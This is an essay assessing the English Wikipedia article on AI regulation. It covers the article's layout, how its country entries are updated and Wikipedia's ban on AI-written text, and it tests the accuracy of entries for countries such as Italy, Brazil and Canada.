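# Wikipedia's "Regulation of artificial intelligence" article as a reference on AI law worldwide

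## What the article contains and how it is arranged

"Regulation of artificial intelligence" is an English-language Wikipedia article about the laws and policies that governments have adopted or are considering for artificial intelligence (AI). It covers 26 countries one by one, the European Union and other groups of states, and international efforts such as treaties, summits and United Nations bodies. Volunteers write the article, anyone may edit it, and no panel of lawyers approves the text before it appears.

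Wikipedia's *Regulation of artificial intelligence* was created on 23 March 2020, according to page data attached to a copy of the article. Its talk page, where editors publicly discuss changes, was active by May of that year, which is consistent with that date. Readers can check the date in the page history, Wikipedia's public record of every version of a page. On 5 December 2026 the article had 30 entries, each about one country or bloc of countries, and 289 numbered footnotes. It had grown since the March 2026 offline copy, in which the latest event dates from December 2025.

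### The parts before the entries

The article opens with two short paragraphs that cover both laws and guidance from bodies that cannot enforce it, such as the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the IEEE, an engineers' association. The next passage, on vocabulary and history, explains that the terms "trustworthy AI", "responsible AI" and "ethical AI" have shifted in meaning over time and that writers often use them interchangeably. It also reports a 2019 study in which Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena found 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, 88% of them from after 2016.

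The next section, headed "Background" in the March 2026 copy, mixes figures and opinions. For example, legislators in 45 US states introduced nearly 700 AI bills in 2024, up from 191 the year before. The section describes Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as supporters of prompt regulation, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and the investor Marc Andreessen as worried that early rules will stifle innovation.

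The next part, "Perspectives", is the most academic. It contains scholars' arguments about what kind of law suits AI, several lists of principles, and some unusual proposals. In one, developers would license models and training data on condition that users follow a code of ethics, and a designated body would enforce the licences. A subsection covers regulation as an answer to the AI control problem, the problem of keeping very capable AI beneficial in the long term. Readers who only want to know the current law can skip most of this part.

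The article then turns to two narrower subjects, AI agents and autonomous weapons. AI agents carry out tasks with little human oversight, and they are hard to regulate because several agents from different companies may act together. The article cites Kathrin Gardhouse and colleagues, who argue that rules tied to fixed points in time, such as the moment of deployment, suit agents badly. The only legislative text in this part is a very early proposal, a discussion draft that US Senator Mark Warner put forward on 29 June 2026. The passage on autonomous weapons covers the talks that states have held since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN arms treaty, and the guiding principles those talks produced in 2018.

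The part on international guidance is long and mostly about institutions. It covers the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that began work in 2020, and the scientific panel on AI that the United Nations set up by resolution in August 2025. It also covers the AI summits at Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, which the article introduces earlier under "Background".

### The entries

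A short preface quotes the law professor Anu Bradford, who contrasts a market-driven approach in the United States with a state-driven one in China and a rights-driven one in the EU. The entries then run in alphabetical order from the African Union to Vietnam, except that the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, comes before Finland. In the March 2026 copy, the G7 was listed with the international bodies.

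Four entries cover groups of states: the African Union, the Council of Europe, the European Union and the G7. The other 26 cover Australia, Azerbaijan, Brazil, Canada, China, Colombia, the Czech Republic, Finland, Germany, India, Israel, Italy, Morocco, New Zealand, Peru, the Philippines, South Africa, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom, the United States, Uruguay and Vietnam. Greece has only a paragraph in the EU entry, about a July 2026 law that implements the EU's AI Act there.

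Editors do not seem to follow a template for the country entries. The Czech entry is two sentences about a national strategy, while Spain's even covers the choice of a building in A Coruña for the country's AI supervisory agency. Ten of the 26 entries give the country's rank in the 2026 Global Index on Responsible AI, which compares 135 countries. The entries also have no fixed place for whether a law is in force and who enforces it, which is what readers most often need to know.

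### Binding law and voluntary guidance

The entries range from binding laws to voluntary guidance, and a document's title may not show which it is. A binding law creates duties that a court or regulator can enforce, usually with a penalty. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that engages in a banned practice risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Voluntary guidance can't be enforced this way, so a company can ignore Canada's 2023 code of conduct for generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content) without breaking the law.

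The "Perspectives" section covers the usual arguments about what scholars call "hard law" and "soft law". Hard law tends to lag behind the technology, and an existing regulator's powers often don't extend beyond its own sector. Soft law is easier to adapt but mostly lacks enforcement.

Plenty of documents in the article are neither. A strategy or plan sets out what a government intends to do. A bill has no force until a legislature passes it, and even then its duties may start months or years later. A treaty binds a state only once the state has ratified it, which is a further step after signing. The main instruments in the article are these:

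| Instrument | What it is | Legal weight |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | EU-wide law that sets duties according to the risk an AI system poses | Binding, with duties that start in stages |
| Framework Convention on AI (2024) | Council of Europe treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Binding on states that ratify it |
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | President Biden's order on AI safety and security | None since January 2025, when President Trump revoked it |
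| Executive Order 14365 (2025) | President Trump's order against state AI laws | Binding on federal agencies |
| China's generative AI measures (2023) | Rules for generative AI services open to the Chinese public | Binding |
| China's labelling measures (2025) | Rules on marking AI-generated content | Binding |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act (passed 2024) | General statute on AI development, safety and transparency | Binding |
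| Vietnam's Law on AI (2025) | General statute with three levels of risk | Binding since March 2026 |
| OECD AI Principles (2019) | Shared values that more than 40 countries have adopted | Voluntary |
| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI (2021) | Ethical standards from the UN's education, science and culture agency | Voluntary |
| G7 code of conduct (2023) | Advice to developers of advanced AI | Voluntary |

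### Three sample entries

The EU entry is largely the history of one law, the AI Act. It goes back to ethics guidelines from 2019 and a white paper (a statement of policy plans) from February 2020, in which the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed to regulate only "high-risk" uses of AI. The formal proposal of April 2021 had four risk categories. The Act bans uses with unacceptable risk, such as social scoring (ranking people by their behaviour, status or personal characteristics). High-risk uses, such as recruitment, remain legal, but the systems must meet requirements on quality, transparency and human oversight. For limited-risk systems, the main duty is to disclose the use of AI, for instance in a deepfake. The Act imposes no duties on minimal-risk systems such as spam filters.

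Legislators later added a category for general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT, which do not fit a scheme built around particular uses. The strictest rules in this category apply to models that pose "systemic risks", notably those whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but the rules for general-purpose models started to apply only in August 2025, and the transparency rules in August 2026. The last stage, for high-risk AI in products, comes in August 2028.

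Most of the US entry is about presidential action. An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies, and a later president can cancel it. Joe Biden's order of October 2023 required developers of the most capable systems to share safety test results with the government before release. Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an order meant to make federal policy override state AI laws. It requires agencies to look for conflicts between state laws and national policy, challenge state laws in court and make some federal funding depend on compliance. State laws on child safety, data centres and government purchasing are exempt.

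Orders are so prominent partly because there is no general statute. Congress has enacted no law that creates broad regulatory authority over AI, according to *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a Congressional Research Service report written during Trump's second term. The states get two short paragraphs at the end of the entry, placed somewhat oddly right after a passage on whether employees may refuse to use AI on religious grounds. The two paragraphs cover a September 2026 order by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to speed up two AI safety laws, and SB 574, an October 2026 California law that requires lawyers to check the material they cite and review what AI produces for them.

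China's entry begins with the "Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan" of July 2017, in which the State Council, the country's cabinet, set out how to promote AI up to 2030. Editors present the plan as the main document governing AI in China, but it sets goals for government. Companies' specific duties come from later "measures" and "provisions", which are binding rules issued by government departments. The best known are the generative AI measures, which are titled "interim" but have been binding since 15 August 2023. They apply to anyone who offers such a service to the Chinese public, including foreign companies, and cover data protection, transparency and accountability for algorithms.

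The 2025 labelling measures add a requirement that AI-generated text, images, audio and video carry both a visible label and metadata about their origin. Online platforms must also try to detect unlabelled AI material and add a notice for consumers. The entry is not strictly chronological, because a paragraph about April 2026, when Chinese authorities told Meta to undo its purchase of the AI company Manus, comes before one on rules from 2022 and 2023.

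### The detailed articles

Wikipedia editors usually summarize a large subject in one article and cover the details in separate ones. The text of "Regulation of artificial intelligence" links to detailed articles such as those on the AI Act, the Framework Convention and China's generative AI measures. A reader who stops at the main article can miss a great deal of law.

The United States is the clearest case. The main article's US entry names no federal statute written for AI, and no AI law of any state except California. The detailed article on the United States has both. At the federal level there is the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which prohibits the publication of AI-generated intimate images without consent and makes platforms remove them. Among the state laws are:

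- California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, which protects whistleblowers and requires companies to publish safety test results
- a Texas act, also in force since January 2026, against AI systems intended to incite violence, self-harm or unlawful discrimination
- New York's RAISE Act, with safety and reporting duties for developers of large frontier models, which should take effect on 1 January 2027
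- Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024, under which companies can be liable for hiding their use of generative AI where consumer law requires disclosure

New York City has had its own rule since July 2023: employers may not use automated hiring tools without an independent audit for bias.

The detailed article also covers presidential orders that the main one omits. An order of June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the federal government access to a new model for up to 30 days before wider release. Another, of 29 September 2026, required federal bodies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", so anyone who searches government websites for recent documents under the old name may not find them.

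According to a note on a talk page, the US article started when students on a course project copied the main article's US section. The wording is consistent with this, since both articles have a sentence that lists the same topics of debate, such as the timeliness of regulation and the roles of states and courts, and cites the same 2018 handbook chapter by John Frank Weaver. The shared wording cannot show which text came first or whether students did the copying, but the two page histories would.

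The main article leaves out Colorado's 2024 AI law, the first comprehensive state law on high-risk AI systems, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May of that year. The US article covers both that law and its replacement, SB 26-189, which Polis signed on 14 May 2026. The replacement drops the focus on high-risk systems and makes companies tell people when AI plays a part in decisions on matters like jobs or housing. A separate article on the Colorado AI Act has far more about the original law, including its impact assessments and its maximum fine of $20,000 per violation, but it is less up to date than the US article. The latest event it covers is a lawsuit from April 2026, and it still gives 30 June 2026 as the date the original law takes effect.

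For the EU, the detailed article is more current than the main one. It covers an amendment of 8 July 2026 that postponed the high-risk rules, which now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as recruitment and from August 2028 to safety components of products. From 2 December 2026, the amendment also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate images published without the consent of the person shown. The main article's EU entry gives the August 2028 date but omits the amendment, the new bans, the Act's fines, and its exemption for systems that serve only military or national security purposes.

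China's draft rules on human-like AI services also have a separate article. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published the draft on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January 2026. The draft covers services that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally. Providers would have to watch for signs of harmful use, bring in a human operator in some cases where a user seems at risk of self-harm, and get explicit consent before training on users' conversations. The text of the main article's China entry does not name or link to the draft, so readers can look it up only if they already know it exists.

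## How changes in the law reach the article

A new AI law gets into the article only if a volunteer chooses to write about it. Wikipedia doesn't assign editors to articles, so nobody has to follow a country's parliament or correct a sentence when a later law makes it outdated. Normally a government acts, a published source reports the action, and a volunteer adds a sentence with a footnote. Other volunteers may then keep, change or delete the sentence.

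### One order, from signature to footnote

Footnotes often give the day on which an editor opened a source, so it is easy to trace how President Trump's order against state AI laws reached the article. Trump signed the order on 11 December 2025, and CNN reported it the next day. An editor opened CNN's report on 13 December, according to a footnote in the March 2026 copy of *Regulation of artificial intelligence*. On 24 December, an editor opened Walter Donway's opinion piece attacking the order, published two days earlier, and the US entry gained a long quotation from it. An editor opened the White House's text of the order on 11 March 2026. These dates show only roughly when the sentences were added, since editors can add a source to an old sentence. The page history has the exact dates.

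The March 2026 copy dates the signing to 12 December, probably following CNN, although the White House footnote beside it is dated 11 December. By December 2026, other editors had corrected the date, put the order's purpose in the first sentence and shortened a quotation from a White House aide, but had left Donway's criticism unchanged.

Between March and December, editors also deleted a 2023 Fox News poll on federal regulation, a paragraph on AI in national cyberdefence, and an uncited sentence saying that Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, had welcomed the G7's principles. Comparing two copies of the article doesn't show why they made these deletions, but editors usually leave a short reason in the page history.

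### The rules on content

Wikipedia's verifiability policy places the burden of proof on whoever adds or restores a statement. That editor meets it with a footnote to a reliable published source that directly supports the statement. Any editor may remove a statement that needs a footnote and has none, without first showing that it is false. The policy does not guarantee that anyone has checked the source, and it allows sources in any language. The Colombian entry, for example, cites mostly government documents in Spanish.

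A neutral point of view means presenting the significant published views fairly, roughly in proportion to their weight in good sources, without taking a side. Naming who holds a view helps. In March, Anu Bradford's contrast between the American, Chinese and European approaches appeared in the article only as something that "has been said". The December text names Bradford, so readers can tell that the contrast is one scholar's summary.

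Wikipedia's ban on original research matters most for legal subjects. An editor may cite a statute for its date or the size of a fine, but may write that a vague clause covers chatbots, or that one country's law is stricter than another's, only by citing a published source that makes that claim. Editors also may not combine two sources to reach a conclusion that neither contains. When editors follow the rule, it keeps out amateur legal opinions, but it also makes the article dependent on whoever has published a commentary, often a law firm. The Australian, Canadian and Italian entries all cite a tracker kept by the firm White & Case.

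Under its conflict-of-interest rule, Wikipedia strongly discourages people from editing articles in which they have a financial or close personal stake. An AI company's lobbyist, for example, or an official who promotes a ministry's strategy, should propose changes on the talk page and let somebody else decide. Anyone paid to edit must disclose who is paying. The rule relies heavily on editors' honesty, since most use pseudonyms.

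Wiki Education is a US non-profit that supports university courses in which students edit Wikipedia. In its *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026), chief technology officer Sage Ross explains that people promoting a product or cause once had to work to imitate an encyclopedia's neutral tone, but AI now does it for them. Even obscure articles have become targets for promotion, because chatbots pick up new Wikipedia edits quickly.

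### The ban on AI-written text

English Wikipedia now prohibits editors from using large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, to write or rewrite articles. An earlier rule, adopted on 24 November 2025 and quoted by Willison (2025), covered only new articles written from scratch, so it did not apply to updates to an existing article like this one.

Volunteers accepted the wider ban on 20 March 2026, after a growing number of reports about AI text had overwhelmed editors, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. Information Age's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles* reports a vote of 40 to 2. The ban applies to existing articles as well as new ones, according to Adair's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (2026). It was still in place on 22 October, when IBTimes UK published *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From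 Using AI* (2026).

Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quotes two exceptions to the ban. Editors may ask an LLM for basic copyedits to their own writing, and use them after checking that the model has added no content of its own. They may also use an LLM to translate articles from another language. An early version of Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models allowed "refinements" rather than "basic copyedits", so editors seem to have tightened the wording within about a week.

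For a reference on law, the main problem with AI text is that its footnotes may not support its statements. Ross said at the Wiki Education event that current models can produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources but usually fail to match a particular claim to a particular source. Oliver Wunsch, who teaches art history at Boston College, reported that every passage flagged as AI-written in his courses had failed the verifiability standard in some way. The article includes a government example of the same weakness, in which South Africa withdrew its April 2026 draft AI policy after a scandal over fake, AI-generated citations in the reference list.

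Enforcement of the ban depends on editors noticing AI text. Wiki Education screens student work with a detector made by Pangram Labs. When the organisation ran years of old assignments through it, the detector flagged nothing from before late 2022. That is good evidence against false alarms, but it doesn't show how much AI text the detector misses. Some of the flags on student work came from AI text already in the Wikipedia article, so the ban doesn't guarantee that an article is free of such text.

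Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, has also ruled out letting AI agents edit directly. He called the problem of invented output "very, very bad" even in newer models (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*). But he also said that agents could alert editors to niche news they would otherwise miss (InternetUA, 2026, *Нема довіри. Вікіпедія не дозволить штучному інтелекту редагувати статті*). Such alerts could help with laws in countries that few English-speaking editors follow.

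### Students and other volunteers

Some of the volunteers have been students. A copy of the talk page from December 2024 has seven notices of university course assignments. Four are from autumn 2020, when the article was about half a year old, and there is one each from summer 2023, autumn 2023 and autumn 2024. Students in such courses research and write part of a Wikipedia article. The notices don't show how much of the text the students wrote.

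There is a good case for student editing, because students have time, access to a university library and a teacher who reads the result. The library matters because chatbots, according to Wunsch, favour free web pages over authoritative books and paywalled scholarship. Whitney Lew James, who teaches first-year writing at the University of Notre Dame, found that a Wikipedia assignment taught the importance of citation better than the literature review it replaced, partly because students knew how many people might read their work. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* also describes outside spot checks on whether the sources cited by new editors in its programmes were real.

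Students often stop editing when their course ends, but the law keeps changing. In the March 2026 copy, 12 footnotes in the passages on the G7, Australia, Canada, China, Israel, Italy and Morocco have retrieval dates between 4 and 9 May 2025, which suggests a similarly short burst of editing. Early May is the end of term at many American universities, so a course is a plausible explanation, but one volunteer could have done the same. In December 2026, 19 months later, the Canadian, Italian and Moroccan entries still contained no law or policy from after that week.

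The December 2024 talk page also rates the article's quality as "Start-class". This is the second-lowest grade on a scale from Stub to Featured Article, and volunteers give it to articles that are developing but still quite incomplete, and whose sources may be inadequate. A single editor can assign any grade up to B, and it stays until somebody changes it. Good Article and Featured Article grades require a formal review. The 2024 rating is weak evidence about the text of December 2026, which has had two more years of additions. Readers can find the current rating at the top of the talk page.

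### March and December 2026 compared

The number of footnotes rose from 214 in the March 2026 copy to 289 in December, an increase of 35%. The number of countries with an entry rose from 17 to 26. Growth was very uneven, as a comparison of the country entries shows:

| Change between the two texts | Countries |
|---|---|
| New entry | Azerbaijan, India, Peru, South Africa, South Korea, Sweden, United Arab Emirates, Uruguay, Vietnam |
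| Later laws, decisions, appointments or debates added | Australia, China, Finland, United Kingdom, United States |
| Only a rank in the 2026 Global Index on Responsible AI added | Brazil, Canada, Colombia, Germany, Italy, Philippines |
| No new events, at most rewording | Czech Republic, Israel, Morocco, New Zealand, Spain, Switzerland |

In about nine months, 12 of the 17 older entries gained no news of any law or policy. Little may have happened in some of those countries, but a reader can't tell that from the entries. The footnote count is also a poor measure of how much the legal content was updated. The nine new entries account for 24 of the December footnotes, and nine more support only the ranks in older entries. Somebody apparently added the same sentence to one country's entry after another, which takes much less work than finding out what each parliament has done.

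Some countries got their entries long after they passed AI laws. South Korea passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024 but still had no entry in March 2026. In 2023, Peru and Uruguay passed the laws that their new entries describe. When a country has no entry, a passing reader has no outdated sentence to correct, so somebody has to write the whole entry.

Editors also tend to add text without revising what is already there. In March, the Finnish entry was a short paragraph about a working group on the EU's AI Act that was expected to finish by 30 June 2026. By December, an editor had added a paragraph on Finnish legislation in force since 1 January 2026. The old forecast still appears just above the new paragraph, in the present tense.

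### Two long delays

The clearest case of a late correction is Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January 2025. More than 13 months later, in the March 2026 copy, the US entry still used the present tense for the order's rule on sharing test results and didn't mention the revocation. The entry had not been abandoned, since someone had opened a source for the next paragraph on 11 March 2026.

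The way verification works may partly explain this. The footnote for Biden's order cited a 2023 New York Times report, which supported the sentence. An editor who checked it would have found nothing wrong, because the report predates the revocation. To catch the error, somebody had to know about the revocation already or look for newer sources. The December text records the revocation, but the sentence about test results is still in the present tense.

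A request about two California bills has gone unmet for longer. In September 2024, the month Governor Gavin Newsom signed them, someone asked on the article's talk page for A.B. 2602 and A.B. 1836 to be added. A.B. 2602 limits contracts that let a company replace a performer with a digital replica, and A.B. 1836 restricts replicas of dead performers. Nobody had replied by the December 2024 copy, and the article still named neither bill on 5 December 2026.

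There may be a good reason to leave the bills out, since California has passed many AI laws and a worldwide survey has room for only a few. But the 2024 copy contains no discussion of this among editors. The person who asked could have added the bills directly, as anyone without a conflict of interest may. A talk-page request has to wait for another volunteer to take it up, and ordinary comments may reach only people who watch the page. By contrast, SB 574, the October 2026 law on lawyers' use of AI, was in the article by 5 December.

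## How accurate, complete and balanced the entries are

Most readers open a country entry to find out whether the country has an AI law and whether it is in force. A test of ten entries gives a rough idea of how well the article covers this. An AI law here means a national statute written mainly for AI, which excludes general privacy and consumer laws.

### Ten entries, one question

| Country | Answer in the entry | Best evidence | Result |
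|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | No AI-specific law as of 2025 | Law firm's tracker, November 2025 | No known error |
| Brazil | A bill "was passed" in May 2023 | Senate record and 2026 press reports: still a bill | Wrong |
| Canada | No law yet, but a bill is pending | The bill lapsed in January 2025 | Partly right |
| Colombia | No specific AI law | Government policy paper, February 2025 | No known error |
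| India | No standalone law, but binding rules on AI-generated content since February 2026 | The ministry's text of the rules | No known error |
| Italy | No standalone AI law | Text of Law 132/2025, in force since October 2025 | Wrong |
| New Zealand | No AI-specific law as of July 2023 | Page by the prime minister's science adviser, July 2023 | No known error |
| South Korea | Passed a law in December 2024 | The law took effect on 22 January 2026 | Partly right |
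| Switzerland | No specific AI law, draft bill due by the end of 2026 | Federal office's page, February 2025 | No known error |
| Vietnam | Law in force since March 2026 | Private database of AI rules | No known error |

Six entries have no known error on this question, two are partly right and two are wrong.

The figure of six may make the article look better than it is. For five of those entries, the answer is that no AI law exists, which no single official document can prove. The evidence for Australia, Colombia, New Zealand and Switzerland dates from 2025 or earlier, so it would not show a law passed in 2026. The test also can't give a general error rate, because it covers only ten chosen entries, and Italy, Brazil and Canada were included because their entries looked doubtful. The entries for the other 16 countries might be better or worse.

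Vietnam's entry shows that a good entry can be short. In 64 words, it gives the year the law was adopted, the month it took effect, its risk levels and the ministry that enforces it. South Korea's entry is more than twice as long and gives the month legislators passed the AI Basic Act, but not the date it took effect.

### Italy, Brazil and Canada

The most serious error concerns Italy, which has an AI law even though the entry states that it "has not enacted standalone AI legislation". Law 132/2025 is dated 23 September 2025 and came into force on 10 October (official text, *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale*, Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025). It made Italy the first EU member state with its own framework AI law, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's client memo, *La nuova legge italiana sull'IA* (2025).

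Under the law, children under 14 need parental consent to use AI. Patients have a right to know when AI is used in their care, and a doctor always makes the treatment decision. When public bodies buy AI, their purchasing platforms may favour suppliers that keep strategic data in Italian data centres.

The entry's sentence is about whether Italy has enacted an AI law, and it has, even if one could argue that the EU's AI Act is still the main AI law there. Under Article 3(5), the Italian law creates no new obligations beyond the AI Act for AI systems and general-purpose models, which is important for companies that build them.

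The sentence was true in May 2025, when editors opened two of the entry's four sources. They opened the other two in June and September 2026, after the law was in force, but didn't correct the sentence.

The Brazil entry describes the 2023 bill as "passed", apparently through a misreading of the page cited in the footnote, which has "introduced" in its title. The Senate approved the bill, number 2338/2023, only on 10 December 2024, after senators had proposed almost 200 amendments (Brasil de Fato, 2024). On 17 March 2025 the Senate sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, for review (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, 2023).

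The bill then stalled. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, said that deputies were still working on the text and that progress depended on talks with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). A month later, Congress had put off the vote until after that year's elections (Startupi, 2026, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*). The bill had still not become law on 5 November, when Caldero (2026), in *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*, described its stage in the Chamber and a clause that would make AI developers pay copyright holders. The entry omits the delay, the copyright clause and the Superior Electoral Court's requirements for 2026, which Startupi called immediate and severe.

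Canada's entry is right that the country has no AI law in force. But it presents the government's voluntary code of conduct as a stopgap until Parliament enacts the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). AIDA was part of Bill C-27, which lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. The information was already out of date when an editor opened the source for the sentence on the code in May 2025. A company that relies on the entry might prepare for a bill that is no longer before Parliament.

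### Errors a reader can spot without outside sources

Some mistakes are visible in the article itself, because two passages disagree or a sentence contradicts its own footnote. The clearest example concerns the Council of Europe's AI treaty. According to the Israeli entry, Israel and 56 other nations signed it in March 2024, but according to the Council of Europe entry, it opened for signature on 5 September 2024 and had 19 signatories by January 2026. The sentence in the Israeli entry now cites a Guardian report dated 5 September 2024, which an editor accessed in July 2026, but it still gives the month as March.

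The same entry also seems to describe one policy twice. It mentions a joint policy paper from December 2023 and then a "first comprehensive national AI policy" from the same month, and both footnotes link to the same government page.

Two other dates don't match their footnotes. The Canadian entry dates the government's introduction of Bill C-27 to November 2022, but the footnote links to the text of the bill's first reading on 16 June. Colombia's national policy on data is dated 2019 in the text but April 2018 in the footnote.

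The Canadian entry also appears to count 2 billion Canadian dollars of funding twice. It describes a federal package of 2.4 billion, including 2 billion for computing, and then "further funding" of 700 million, 1 billion and 300 million. The last three amounts add up to exactly 2 billion, so they are almost certainly the parts of the computing money.

Several passages have the wrong tense:

- The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance "will take place" in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, five months before the date of the text.
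- The European Commission's 2020 consultation on an AI law is "ongoing", although the same entry records that the resulting Act entered into force in 2024.
- The Philippine election commission is looking at rules on deepfakes that could apply "as early as" the 2025 elections.
- A proposal for a Moroccan AI agency is "new", but the report in the footnote is from April 2024.

These errors do little harm because readers can see from the dates that the text is old. Mistakes about what a law contains are harder to notice. According to the EU entry, the AI Act will prohibit emotion recognition, with some exemptions. The Act bans it only in workplaces and education, and the ban has applied since February 2025. The footnote for this claim cites expert comments from December 2023, before the Act's wording was final. The entry also gives the threshold for the most powerful general-purpose models in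 FLOPS, a unit of computing speed, but the Act's threshold is the total number of operations used in training.

According to the entry on Spain, the country's AI agency began enforcing a "new law" on unlabelled AI content in April 2025. But the cabinet had approved only a draft bill a month earlier, and parliament still had to vote on it. The entry's source is a blog post by AI or Not, a company that sells AI-detection tools and so has an interest in such rules.

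A few footnotes look unreliable. One supports a sentence about the Munich Convention, a proposal by academics for a treaty on AI and human rights, but its identifier matches the pattern used by *Energies*, a journal on energy research. This may be a copying mistake or an AI invention, and readers shouldn't rely on the footnote in either case. According to the entry on China, the United States and China agreed at a summit in September 2026 to hold talks on AI. The source is a think tank's analysis dated 21 September, and its title suggests that the summit hadn't happened yet. If so, it can't confirm what the two governments agreed.

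### Missing countries and laws

At least three places with a general AI law have no entry. Japan passed a law to promote AI in May 2025, which relies on cooperation and has no penalties for companies. Kazakhstan's president signed an AI law in November 2025, and Taiwan's legislature passed a basic act on AI that December. The article mentions Japan only in passing, for instance as a founding member of the Global Partnership on AI, and doesn't mention Kazakhstan or Taiwan.

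Singapore has no general AI law, but its voluntary frameworks for companies are well known. The article omits them, though it includes voluntary documents from Colombia and the United Arab Emirates.

The AI Act applies directly in every EU member state, but the German and Czech entries don't mention it. The German entry is almost entirely about a roadmap for technical standards, and even gives the page counts of its 2020 and 2022 editions. Someone who reads only that entry could conclude that Germany has no binding AI rules. France, which hosted the 2025 AI summit, has no entry.

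The state laws missing from the US entry include the three best known on AI safety and discrimination: California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act), New York's RAISE Act and the Colorado AI Act. The entry mentions "two recent AI safety laws" in California but doesn't name them, so readers can't easily look them up. It also omits the export controls on advanced AI chips, which have limited sales to China since October 2022. This is inconsistent, even if some people would class the controls as trade policy, because the Chinese entry covers the order to Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, which is also about keeping technology out of foreign hands.

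Wikipedia editors could reply that a summary should leave the state laws to the detailed article on the United States, which covers all three. This is a reasonable defence of a short US entry, though it would be stronger if the entry named the main laws before referring readers elsewhere. The defence doesn't apply to Japan, which has no entry and so no link to follow, or to Italy, about which the main article makes a false statement.

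### How the article divides its space

An entry's length has little to do with the importance of the country's law. Brazil's entry has about 530 words and the US entry about 485. Spain's has about 280 and South Korea's 155, though South Korea has a general AI law in force.

The content is also lopsided. About 450 of the 530 words on Brazil cover a 2021 bill that never became law, and only about 50 cover the bill now before the Chamber of Deputies. The US entry has 81 words on religious objections to using AI at work and only 102 on state regulation.

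Part of the Spanish entry seems to be an automatic excerpt from Wikipedia's article on the Spanish AI agency, because the internal label of one footnote begins with that article's title. This would explain why a worldwide survey includes the choice of the agency's building, since no editor would have had to select that detail.

### Opinion and slant

The entry on Brazil most clearly breaks Wikipedia's neutrality rule. It states that, "as easily observed", the 2021 bill lacks binding clauses and is full of "relaxed guidelines", and elsewhere that the bill "failed to thoroughly and carefully address" accountability. These criticisms may be fair, and the entry cites a journal article by Luca Belli and colleagues for some of them. But the paragraph with the harshest language has only one footnote, to a Brazilian research organisation, and attributes one criticism to unnamed "experts". The entry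 includes no response from the bill's supporters.

The coverage of President Trump's December 2025 order is unbalanced in a different way. The entry gives Will Scharf, a White House aide, 28 words to explain the order's purpose, and Walter Donway, who writes from a free-market position, 59 words to attack it as central planning. It doesn't quote any state official, consumer group or constitutional lawyer, whose objections would be quite different from Donway's. It also doesn't discuss whether the order is legal, although that question appears in the headline of an NPR report cited in a footnote.

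The UK entry leans towards regulation. It gives the government's reasons for not legislating early in one sentence, then quotes 40 words from Sarah Mullally, the Archbishop of Canterbury, telling ministers to "have backbone". Editors seem to have added whichever striking quotation they came across, and these passages don't amount to a consistent political slant.

The Global Index on Responsible AI is a better candidate for undue prominence. All ten of its country pages in the footnotes have the same retrieval date, 12 September 2026, and only the Philippine entry adds an independent news report. The sentences about the index don't explain what it measures. It can't mainly measure the strength of binding law, because South Korea ranks 37th while Colombia, which has no AI statute, ranks 26th. Some details are also more flattering than informative, such as Canada's rank of "1st in Northern America",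 where the only other large country is the United States. None of this proves that anyone connected with the index added the sentences, since an enthusiastic volunteer could have added them.

The choice of sources may also slant the entries. Of the 183 footnotes that first appear in the country and bloc entries, only about a dozen (roughly 7%) link to a law, bill, decree, order or court ruling on an official site. The entries for Azerbaijan, Peru and South Korea do well by this measure. The EU entry does not link to the official text of the AI Act. Its only link to the Act's wording is to a page about Article 14 on an unofficial site, and editors also cite that page for a description of a 2020 white paper, published four years before the Act.

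Many other footnotes lead to ministries' press releases and strategies, which are official, but governments write them to present their policies in a good light. Law firms' summaries are often clearer than the statutes, but they go out of date just as the article does. Official texts can mislead too, as in Canada's entry, which links to a bill whose text doesn't show that it later lapsed.

### Research on Wikipedia's accuracy and coverage

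The best-known test of Wikipedia's accuracy is Jim Giles's 2005 comparison with Encyclopaedia Britannica in *Nature*. Experts reviewed 42 pairs of science articles and found about four inaccuracies per article in Wikipedia and three in Britannica. Britannica disputed the method. The result is also a poor guide to articles on AI law, because a description of a pending bill may be false within a month, far sooner than a description of a chemical element.

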